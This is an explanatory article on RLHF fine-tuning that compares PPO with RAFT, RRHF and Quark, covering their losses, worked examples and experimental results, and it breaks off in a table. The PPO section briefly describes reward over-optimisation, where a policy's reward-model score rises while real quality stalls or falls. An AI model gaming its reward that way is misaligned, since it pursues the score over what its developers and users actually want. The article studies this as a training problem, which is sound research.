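# RRHF, RAFT and Quark compared with PPO: fine-tuning language models on their own ranked or reward-labelled samples

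## What does PPO do in RLHF, and why did people look for a replacement?

RAFT, RRHF and Quark are three methods for fine-tuning a language model on sampled responses scored by a reward function. Researchers published them in 2022 and 2023 as simpler substitutes for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. At the time, PPO was the usual last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

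A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of a response written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for picking actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, represented by $\pi$. PPO and its substitutes try to move probability from worse responses to better ones.

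A pretrained model is good at continuing web text, which is different from helping the user. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and training with PPO against that reward model. Human labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. A recent tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still presents the stages in the same order.

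### The pipeline on one prompt

Much of the work on PPO's substitutes uses Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn saw two candidate replies. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training has to treat the other reply as the preferred one. The crowdworkers made roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers checked a sample and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

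*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one entry. The prompt is a conversation in which a user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more, the assistant suggests reminding her how nice the food tastes, and the user concedes that there is room to do more of that. In the reply that the crowdworker chose, $y_w$, the assistant suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and mentioning the work behind a meal, such as finding the ingredients and preparing the kitchen. The rejected reply, $y_l$, is a single vague question about "more harmonious interactions".

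SFT comes first. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of a target response, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations by hired labelers as targets. With HH, researchers usually use the chosen replies, so SFT trains the policy to produce the advice about appreciating her cooking, one token at a time. The loss doesn't use the rejected reply, and it doesn't reward a reply that would have been better than the chosen one.

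The second stage builds the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, in place of token probabilities. To fit such a number to pairwise choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

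A gap of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the human comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the network gives the appreciative reply 1.5 and the vague question 0.5. The loss on this pair is then 0.31. If the scores were swapped, it would be 1.31, so gradient descent pushes the scores apart in the direction the crowdworker indicated. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before the next stage so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

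In the third stage the policy generates its own replies and the reward model scores them. The aim is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

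The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

The KL penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the model used for training were clearly higher, a case of reward over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which typically lowered the reward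 by less than 0.1 points, and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Dong and colleagues regard an explicit penalty as crucial to stable PPO training.

### One round of PPO

Ordinary backpropagation cannot optimize this objective. The reward model scores a finished text, and each token in that text is a discrete random draw, so no gradient runs from the score back to the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of those that did better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO for this kind of learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper presented PPO as a simpler alternative to its predecessor, trust region policy optimization.

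A round begins with sampling. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, for instance a new reply to the cooking question. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, $T$, while every token carries its own share of the KL penalty. The reward at token $t$ is therefore

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

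One score for a reply of a hundred tokens or more is thin information about which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a further network, the value model (or critic). From the prompt and the unfinished reply, it predicts the total reward still to come, $V(x, y_{<t})$. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better things went than this prediction. The usual estimate adds up the surprises from position $t$ onwards, with later ones discounted by a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

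$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose the value model predicted 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, and the finished reply scored 2.0. With $\lambda = 1$, the token's advantage is the final score minus the first prediction, or 1.5. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the change in the prediction, or 0.3. The first estimate uses the actual score but is noisy, because it credits the token with everything that happened afterwards. The second is less noisy, but it is only as accurate as the value model's predictions.

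The policy update comes next. Sampling from a large model is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch. During those steps the policy drifts away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the batch. (This is a different model from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$: PPO replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ every round and never changes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.) The probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

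tracks the drift token by token, and PPO maximises a clipped version of ratio times advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With the common choice $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled and has a positive advantage, the objective increases as its probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so there is still a gradient to raise the probability again.

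Clipping helped in Schulman and colleagues' own experiments on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. After updating the policy and the value model, PPO uses the new policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and starts the next round with fresh samples.

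A standard PPO implementation uses four models at once. It trains the policy, which generates text, and the value model, whose predictions it uses to calculate the advantages. The reference model and the reward model stay fixed, but PPO needs their outputs in every round.

### What the critics objected to

*RRHF*, *RAFT* and *Quark* all accepted that PPO worked but objected to what it took to make it work. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) criticised the number of settings, including those for how cautious the updates are, how to shape the reward and how to estimate the advantage. These settings also interact. In *RAFT*, Dong and colleagues searched over three KL weights and two learning rates for their PPO baseline, but they did not tune the sampling configuration because the KL estimate seemed to break down when they used a more elaborate one. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues,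 2022) called PPO's additional settings "sometimes finicky", naming the clipping width and the schedules that adjust the KL penalty during training.

Another complaint was that PPO is sensitive to the scale and variance of the reward. Scale matters because PPO uses the reward's numerical value. Multiplying every score by ten makes the KL penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward, although the reward model still ranks every pair of responses the same way. Lu and colleagues described deep reinforcement learning in general as "highly sensitive to variance in the reward function" and saw the value model as a way to reduce that sensitivity. The reward's arbitrary zero point can also cause problems. Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score of their reward model so that rewards would start near zero in PPO training. They found that training was typically more stable with the subtraction,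 although a value model could in principle learn to absorb such a constant.

The complaint about memory is the easiest to verify. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, small even then, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. They settled for a 3-billion-parameter reward model and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full set of weights. They had also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the human-preferred reply in about 82% of validation pairs against 76% for the 3-billion-parameter one, but they could not use it with PPO on that hardware.

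The burden varies with the design. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and some implementations attach the value model to the policy as an extra output layer. Newer reinforcement-learning methods such as RLOO and GRPO drop the value model and instead compare several responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that many of PPO's components were unnecessary for language models.

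### Best-of-n, the alternative without training

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which many papers call rejection sampling, was already a way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. It draws $n$ responses to the prompt, scores each one, and shows the user the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged.

Best-of-n sampling was a strong competitor to PPO. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, and compared PPO with best-of-n using the same reward model. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the supervised model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO-trained model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Part of the gap may be specific to browsing, since 64 attempts can visit many more web pages than one, and the best-of-64 system also used far more computation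 on each question. Still, the result showed that sampling with a reward model could do much of what people wanted from PPO.

A best-of-64 system generates and scores 64 answers for every query, for as long as it is in service. Bai and colleagues, who mostly used $n = 16$ when they collected data this way, raised their crowdworkers' pay after the workers pointed out how slow these models were. Small values of $n$ are more tolerable. According to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), $n = 2$ doubles the computation needed for generation but adds only a modest delay, because modern serving software can produce both responses in parallel.

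Sampling more candidates does not always produce a better answer. As the number of candidates $n$ grows, the choice depends more on the reward model's scores for unusual responses, which are its least reliable. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) contains an example in which the score keeps rising with $n$ while accuracy peaks and then declines.

### Sample, score, then train as usual

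RAFT, RRHF and Quark move best-of-n sampling from inference into training. They sample responses to a large set of prompts, score them with the reward function, and train on the scored responses with either the likelihood loss of SFT or a simple ranking loss. If training succeeds, the model can produce in one sample the kind of response that best-of-n would have selected. None of the three needs a value model, because how a response compares with the other samples already indicates whether it is good. Sampling, scoring and training can also run one after another, so the reward model need not share memory with the policy during training. Unlike PPO, these methods do not try to assign credit token by token, so every token in a selected response contributes to the likelihood loss, including those in weak sentences.

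The three methods use the scores differently. Quark (Lu et al., May 2022) sorts the samples into reward bands and trains on all of them, adding a special token to each input to identify the sample's band. When the model is in use, the input includes the top band's token. RRHF (Yuan et al., April 2023) trains the policy so that its log-probabilities for the responses to a prompt follow the same order as their rewards, with an SFT loss on the best response. RAFT (Dong et al., April 2023) fine-tunes on only the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to each prompt, then repeats the process with the improved model.

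## How does RAFT train on the best of several samples?

RAFT is short for "Reward rAnked FineTuning". Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, after one epoch of SFT (a single pass through the data) on the chosen replies in the HH dataset. One round of RAFT then went like this:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts from a pool of about 82,000, and sample $n$ responses to each from the current policy at a chosen temperature, a setting for how random the sampling is.
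2. Score every response with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current policy on the 2,048 kept responses for two epochs.

The next round starts from the updated policy with another batch of prompts. Training ends when the reward stops rising. This took 15 to 18 rounds with $n = 8$ and 10 to 12 rounds with $n = 16$ or $32$. At $n = 32$, the policy generates 65,536 responses per round, and RAFT discards 63,488 of them.

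For prompt $x_i$ with sampled responses $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n}$, the selection and the loss are

$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le n} r_\phi(x_i, y_{i,j}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i^{*} \mid x_i)$$

The reward affects only the choice of $y_i^{*}$. The loss is the SFT loss, computed on the policy's best response instead of a human-approved one.

If a policy could represent any distribution, it would maximize expected reward by putting all its probability on the best response to each prompt. Searching every possible response is infeasible, so RAFT approximates the best one by taking the best of $n$ samples. Fine-tuning on a fixed collection of good responses would be simpler, but the collection would have to cover whatever the best policy might write, and there are far too many possible responses for that. RAFT samples again in each round, so its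 training data improves along with the policy.

### One prompt through a round

For the question about getting a girlfriend to cook more, the policy might sample $n = 4$ replies that suggest bargaining with her (0.6), ask a vague question (−0.3), propose that the couple cook together (2.0), and recommend new recipes (1.1). These rewards are invented, and their average is 0.85. RAFT keeps the reply about cooking together, and fine-tuning raises the probability of each of its tokens. One example among 2,048 moves the policy only slightly, but the others in the batch push it in similar directions. A few rounds later, four replies to a similar question might score 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.3. The average has risen to 1.4, and the best reply is a better training target than the earlier one.

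The three rejected replies have no effect on training. RAFT treats the decent suggestion about recipes exactly like the vague question, whereas PPO would distinguish between them. RAFT also gives the best reply to a prompt the same weight however low its score. If the four replies had scored −4, −3, −2.5 and −2, the last would count as much in training as a reply that scored 2.0.

Dong and colleagues considered a version that avoids this by sampling one response to each prompt and training on the top $1/n$ of the whole batch. It needs fewer samples, but it requires comparing scores across prompts. Their reward model was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 on a question about cooking may not indicate the same quality as a 2.0 on a question about homework. They therefore ranked responses within each prompt. Because RAFT uses only the order of the scores,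 changing the reward's scale or zero point also doesn't affect which responses it selects.

Keeping one response per prompt gives every prompt equal weight, which matters when the reward is only right or wrong and many responses tie for first place. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to check computer code, compared RAFT on all the correct responses with RAFT on at most five per prompt. The capped version scored 67.2 and the uncapped version 51.2. Easy prompts produce more correct responses than hard ones, so without a cap they dominate the training data.

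### How many samples?

The table shows how the trained models did on 4,608 held-out prompts. Every model answered at temperature 0.7, whatever temperature RAFT had used in training. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences in the model's responses that are distinct.

| Training temperature | $n$ | Test reward | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before RAFT | – | 0.772 | 25.0% |
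| 0.85 | 8 | 2.180 | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 16 | 2.251 | 23.9% |
| 0.85 | 32 | 2.329 | 24.5% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2.198 | 23.0% |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.143 | 26.3% |
| 1.0 | 32 | 2.294 | 25.8% |

With eight samples per prompt at temperature 0.85, RAFT raised the reward by 1.41. Quadrupling the number of samples added only another 0.15. Dong and colleagues explain the small return with a standard inequality. If the rewards for a prompt lie in a range of width $B$ and average $\bar r(x)$, then

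$$\bar r(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le n} r_\phi(x, y_j)\Big] \;\le\; \bar r(x) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{2}}$$

The expected gain from picking the best of $n$ samples therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Going from 8 samples to 32 raises this upper bound by 29%, and doubling the bound for 8 samples would take 4,096.

The bound is too loose to estimate the gains in these experiments, since from $n = 8$ upwards it allows a gain larger than $B$, which is impossible. It is still useful for showing how the gain grows with $n$. Assuming normally distributed rewards gives more realistic numbers. With standard deviation $s$, the best of 8, 16 and 32 samples is expected to exceed the mean by about $1.42s$, $1.77s$ and $2.07s$, so each doubling of the number of samples adds slightly less than the one before.

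The main argument for running many rounds with a moderate $n$, rather than one round with a very large $n$, is that each round raises the policy's average reward and the next round selects from the improved policy's samples. In the learning curve for $n = 8$, the policy's reward rises towards the best-of-8 reward, which is also rising.

Results from other tasks support resampling, though the size of the benefit varies. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with 192 samples per prompt. The model reached 70.1% accuracy on test problems when the samples were drawn in three rounds with fine-tuning in between, compared with 66.9% when all 192 came from the model before fine-tuning. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) found that a second round of sampling for machine translation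 added 5.3 points of reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, on one German–English dataset but only 0.8 on an English–Chinese one.

Even after many rounds of RAFT, a single response from the policy had a lower average reward than the best of eight from the SFT model it started from. At temperature 0.7, the best of eight SFT responses averaged 3.41. A single response averaged 0.772 before RAFT and 2.198 after, which closed a little over half of the gap. The comparison is rough because Dong and colleagues also found that the reward in this run was much lower on test prompts than in training. But it suggests that someone who can generate eight samples per query would still gain from best-of-n.

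### Temperature: reward against variety

To sample at temperature $\lambda$, the software divides the model's raw score for each possible next token by $\lambda$ before converting the scores to probabilities. At $\lambda = 1$, it samples from the model's own distribution. Lower values favour the more likely tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 0.88 and 0.12.

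Raising the sampling temperature gives a best-of-n method more varied responses to choose from, but more of them are bad. The second effect was stronger for the SFT version of LLaMA-7B, whose average best-of-8 reward before RAFT fell from 3.41 at temperature 0.7 to 2.91 at 0.85 and 2.48 at 1.0.

Most of that gap disappeared during training. The final test rewards were 2.198, 2.180 and 2.143, close enough that, without error bars, the order might be due to chance. The difference in variety was clearer. RAFT at temperature 0.7 made the model's phrasing more repetitive than it was after SFT, while RAFT at 1.0 made it slightly less repetitive. Increasing $n$ to 32 at temperature 1.0 recovered the lost reward and kept most of the variety. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger $n$ to compensate. They warn that above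 1.0 their SFT model might produce random symbols, which would destabilise training.

The best temperature depends on the model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) found that a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples from a chat model already trained with RLHF. A plausible reason is that training against a reward concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses, so it takes a higher temperature to get the same spread.

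The table's measure of variety can miss this kind of narrowing because it pools responses to thousands of prompts. A policy could use a wide vocabulary overall and still give nearly the same answer every time it is asked the same question. Several of RAFT's original developers worked on *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which directly measured the randomness of the policy's next-token choices on mathematics problems. This randomness fell quickly under RAFT, which left the policy with fewer new solutions to learn from.

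### The optional KL term

RAFT's loss has no KL penalty. Dong and colleagues offer one as an option, and they put it into the ranking. Instead of the plain reward, RAFT can rank the responses by

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and then fine-tune on the winner exactly as before. Suppose that in a late round the two best replies to a prompt score 2.0 and 1.8. The current policy is 55 times as likely as the reference model to write the first of them, a log-ratio of 4, and 2.7 times as likely to write the other, a log-ratio of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the adjusted scores are 1.6 and 1.7, so RAFT trains on the reply that has drifted less. With $\beta = 0.01$ they are 1.96 and 1.79, and the original winner stays ahead.

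This kind of penalty is weaker than PPO's, which pushes directly against drift from the reference model. It has no effect in the first round, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Later, it can only affect which of the policy's sampled responses is chosen, so it doesn't change the ranking if they have all drifted equally far.

In the experiments, with $n = 8$ and temperature 1.0, penalty coefficients of 0, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1 gave test rewards of 2.143, 2.087, 2.038 and 2.029. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference model but did not make it more fluent, at least as measured by perplexity. Dong and colleagues used perplexity to measure how badly a model predicts human-preferred replies, so lower is better. It was 3.92 without the penalty and 3.95 with any of the three positive coefficients, compared with 3.78 for the SFT model. The penalty also requires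 more computation, since both models have to process every sampled response. Dong and colleagues let users decide whether they need an explicit limit on drift from the reference model.

### Learning from another model's samples

RAFT's loss does not require the responses to come from the model being trained. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older and smaller open model that started with a test reward of −1.23. Training it with RAFT on its own best samples raised the reward to 0.210. Training it on the best of 32 samples from LLaMA-7B, collected while LLaMA-7B was itself going through RAFT, raised the reward to 0.739, close to LLaMA-7B's reward after SFT (0.772). GPT-Neo's responses were also slightly more varied when it trained on LLaMA-7B's samples.

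The experiment shows that a weak model can gain more from a stronger model's filtered output than from its own. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filtering, because there was no comparison with unfiltered LLaMA samples. LLaMA-7B, unlike GPT-Neo, had also been through SFT on the HH dataset, so some of the improvement may come indirectly from the human-preferred replies in that dataset.

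One set of samples can be used to train a whole family of models. At Meta, Touvron and colleagues generated samples with only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and trained the smaller ones on its output. In mathematics, the samples can come from another company's model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a common recipe in which a model such as GPT-4 writes several solutions to each problem and a second model trains on those with the right answer.

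### RAFT's relatives

Several other methods alternate between generating good responses and imitating them. Expert iteration (2017) finds better responses with a search procedure such as Monte Carlo tree search, whereas RAFT draws more samples. STaR (2022) generates one solution per problem, supplies the correct answer as a hint when the model fails, and retrains from the original model each time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, introduced for mathematics in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), runs a single round and keeps varied correct solutions to a problem instead of only one. ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues) samples a large dataset once and fine-tunes on it several times with a rising reward threshold, so a prompt may contribute many responses or none. It also mixes in the original training data to stop the policy from drifting.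 *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST for right-or-wrong rewards and restarted from the base model in every round, while RAFT continues from the current policy. Restarting gave similar results to continuing on the training task and much better results on other tasks.

Xiong and colleagues later treat "RAFT" and "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" as synonyms, and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, adds "best-of-N" as a third. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rejection sampling means fine-tuning the starting checkpoint on the top responses, in a single round in the basic recipe. A result reported under one of these names may therefore come from one round of training or many, using one response per prompt or all the correct ones.

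Some recent projects use the original recipe with few changes. *GUIDE* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give advice on research ideas, sampling 16 pieces of advice for each of 1,000 ideas per round and keeping the best. Others use the recipe alongside reinforcement learning. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling responses from a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning, picking the best with a reward model, and using them for another stage of SFT. The model's average score across benchmarks rose from 75.3 to 76.3.

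## How does RRHF learn from a ranking of responses?

In RRHF, short for "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback", Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University train the policy to rank several candidate responses to each prompt in the same order as the reward model does. RRHF therefore also learns from the lower-ranked responses, which RAFT discards.

In Yuan and colleagues' main experiments on the HH dataset, each prompt had six candidates ($n = 6$). Two were the dataset's own chosen and rejected replies, and the starting model generated the other four by beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This tends to produce near-copies of one response, so they also tried diverse beam search, which penalises the parallel searches for picking the same tokens.

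The candidate responses can come from the policy, a person or a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues did all their sampling before training. For a 7-billion-parameter model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, sampling took four to six hours and training took another four to six.

### The ranking loss

The policy's score for candidate $y_i$ is its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

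Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate. If $r_i$ is the reward model's score for the same candidate, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

The sum covers every pair in which candidate $i$ has the lower reward. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy already gives the better candidate the higher score. Otherwise it adds the difference between the two scores.

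Suppose there are three candidate replies to the question about getting a girlfriend to cook more. These numbers are invented:

| Reply | Reward $r$ | Policy's score $p$ | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook together | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| Try new recipes | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| Vague question | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.22 |

The policy gives both suggestions a higher score than the vague question, as it should, so those two pairs add nothing to the ranking loss. But it scores the recipes above cooking together, while the reward model ranks cooking together higher. That pair adds $-0.9 - (-1.2) = 0.3$, which is the whole ranking loss. Gradient descent raises the score for cooking together and lowers the score for the recipes until the two are equal, perhaps at −1.05, and the loss is zero.

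The loss depends only on the order of the rewards. If cooking together had a reward of −0.99 instead of −0.5, the loss would still be 0.3. Yuan and colleagues argue that rewards for different prompts may not be comparable, which is also why RAFT ranks within each prompt. But the gap between two responses to the *same* prompt is informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.5 means that people should prefer the better response 82% of the time, while a gap of 0.01 means they should prefer it barely more than half the time. RRHF treats both gaps alike, so it can train the model to follow an order that is mostly noise. *Offline RLHF Methods Need More Accurate Supervision Signals* (2024) proposes weighting the pairs by the difference in reward, estimated by a model that reads both responses together.

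### Why the score is an average

Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so comparing totals favours short responses. For example, if each token has probability 0.5 in a 10-token reply and 0.7 in a 40-token reply, the totals are −6.9 and −14.3. The shorter reply scores higher, even though the policy gives each of its tokens a lower probability. The averages per token are −0.69 and −0.36, so the longer reply scores higher when averages are compared.

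Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used the same average in a later method, *SimPO*, and explained the problem with using totals. Whenever the preferred response is longer, training on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response higher. When they removed the averaging, their models wrote longer and worse responses.

Ranking responses by this average reliably matches ranking them by likelihood only when they are the same length, although *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the two rankings as matching when the model generates text. In the example, the 40-token reply has the better average, but the policy is about 1,500 times as likely to produce the 10-token reply word for word.

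The average nevertheless reflects what the model will write more closely than does the score in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular later method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO compares how far each response's probability has risen relative to the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

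### The likelihood loss

A policy can satisfy the ranking loss and still write badly. If the scores of all three replies about cooking fell by the same amount, their order wouldn't change, but the lost probability would move to other responses, and the ranking loss doesn't control which ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates a related problem in DPO, where training lowers the likelihood of both responses in a pair and thereby raises the probability of a third response outside the pair.

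RRHF therefore adds the SFT loss on the candidate with the highest reward, $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

With a single candidate there are no pairs to rank, and RRHF reduces to SFT.

The likelihood loss in this formula is a sum over tokens, while the ranking loss uses averages. If the reply about cooking together is 100 tokens long, its likelihood loss is 120, compared with a ranking loss of 0.3. For each token of the best reply, the gradient from the likelihood loss is also 100 times as large as the gradient from one misordered pair. Averaging the likelihood loss over tokens would reduce it to 1.2 and make the two terms comparable. This choice matters when reimplementing RRHF. Meng and colleagues gave the likelihood term an adjustable weight when they used the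 method as a baseline. The ranking loss had a clear effect in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which is easier to explain if their code averaged the likelihood loss than if it summed it.

### The debt to summarisation

Yuan and colleagues adapted the ranking loss from BRIO, a method for training models to summarise news articles. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed BRIO because raising the probability of one reference summary, as SFT does, doesn't teach a model which of two imperfect summaries is better. They had BART, a text-generation model from 2020, write several summaries of each article, and picked the best and worst by ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.80% of the time. Training with the ranking loss increased this to 79.63%. The summaries' scores also rose, from 44.29 to 47.78 on the version of ROUGE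 that counts single words.

One difference between the two methods is that BRIO's loss has a margin, so the best candidate's score has to beat the second's by a set amount $\lambda$, the third's by $2\lambda$, and so on. Yuan and colleagues left this out because $\lambda$ takes time to tune and they got good results without it. Without a margin, RRHF's ranking loss for a pair falls to zero as soon as the scores are tied. Meng and colleagues included a margin in SimPO and found that increasing it improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse. When both methods started from the base version of Mistral-7B, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark was 21.5%, compared with 11.6% for RRHF. SimPO also uses a smoother loss and drops the likelihood term, so the margin may account for only part of the difference.

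Liu and colleagues got their best summaries by giving the ranking loss 100 times the weight of the likelihood loss. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 on dialogue, and both gave worse results than a weight of 1. Both groups kept the likelihood loss in their main method. In BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, although it could still choose between summaries from another model.

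The ranking can come from almost any measure of quality. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks each candidate summary largely by its similarity to the other candidates, to reduce invented facts.

### Which candidates help?

Yuan and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models with RRHF: LLaMA, Alpaca (LLaMA fine-tuned by Stanford researchers to follow instructions), and Alpaca after further SFT on HH's chosen replies. They varied where the candidates came from. The table gives average rewards on test prompts before and after training, and the average reward of the best candidate for each training prompt. "Own samples" are four responses from diverse beam search.

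| Starting model | Candidates | Before | Best candidate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Dataset replies | −1.18 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
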